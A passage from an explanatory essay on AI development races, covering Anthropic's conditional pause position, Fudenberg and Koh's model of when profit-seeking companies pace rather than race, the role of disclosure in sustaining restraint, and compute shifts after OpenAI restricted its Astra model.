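A slowdown also needs more disclosure, because each company has to know that the others have slowed down too. In June Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought that a company pausing alone would mostly change who was in the lead. It wanted any agreement to specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. It warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly kept training could take the lead.

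Fudenberg and Koh examined whether companies that care only about profit might hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from zero to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race despite this risk or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research.

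For two companies that start level with each other and with safety research, and that face a constant yearly risk *λ* whenever they are ahead of it, pacing is more profitable than racing if

*λ* > (1 − *g*) × *a*,

where *a* is the yearly growth in profits when both race. If safety research advances at half of full speed and racing makes profits grow by 20 per cent a year, the risk of disaster has to exceed about 10 per cent a year before both would be better off pacing. A public that bears most of the harm would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies which cared about the harm to others would find restraint easier.

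Companies may race even when both would be better off holding back, since each may still gain by racing while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only stable outcome in this kind of play when the risk is low, and that pacing prevails when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, so the outcome depends heavily on what each company expects the other to do.

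Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company is more tempted to break an agreement if it can build a lead for months before its rival notices. Kokotajlo's three to nine months between a capability and its announcement would be such a delay. A disclosure that might intensify a race could therefore also help end one, if it comes soon enough and others can check it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of such races, finds that transparency and trust reinforce each other in some circumstances but can substitute for each other in others, so more openness will not help equally in every case.

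In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after finding signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power it devoted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2 per cent, but the amount devoted to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how companies use the computing power that a restriction frees up.
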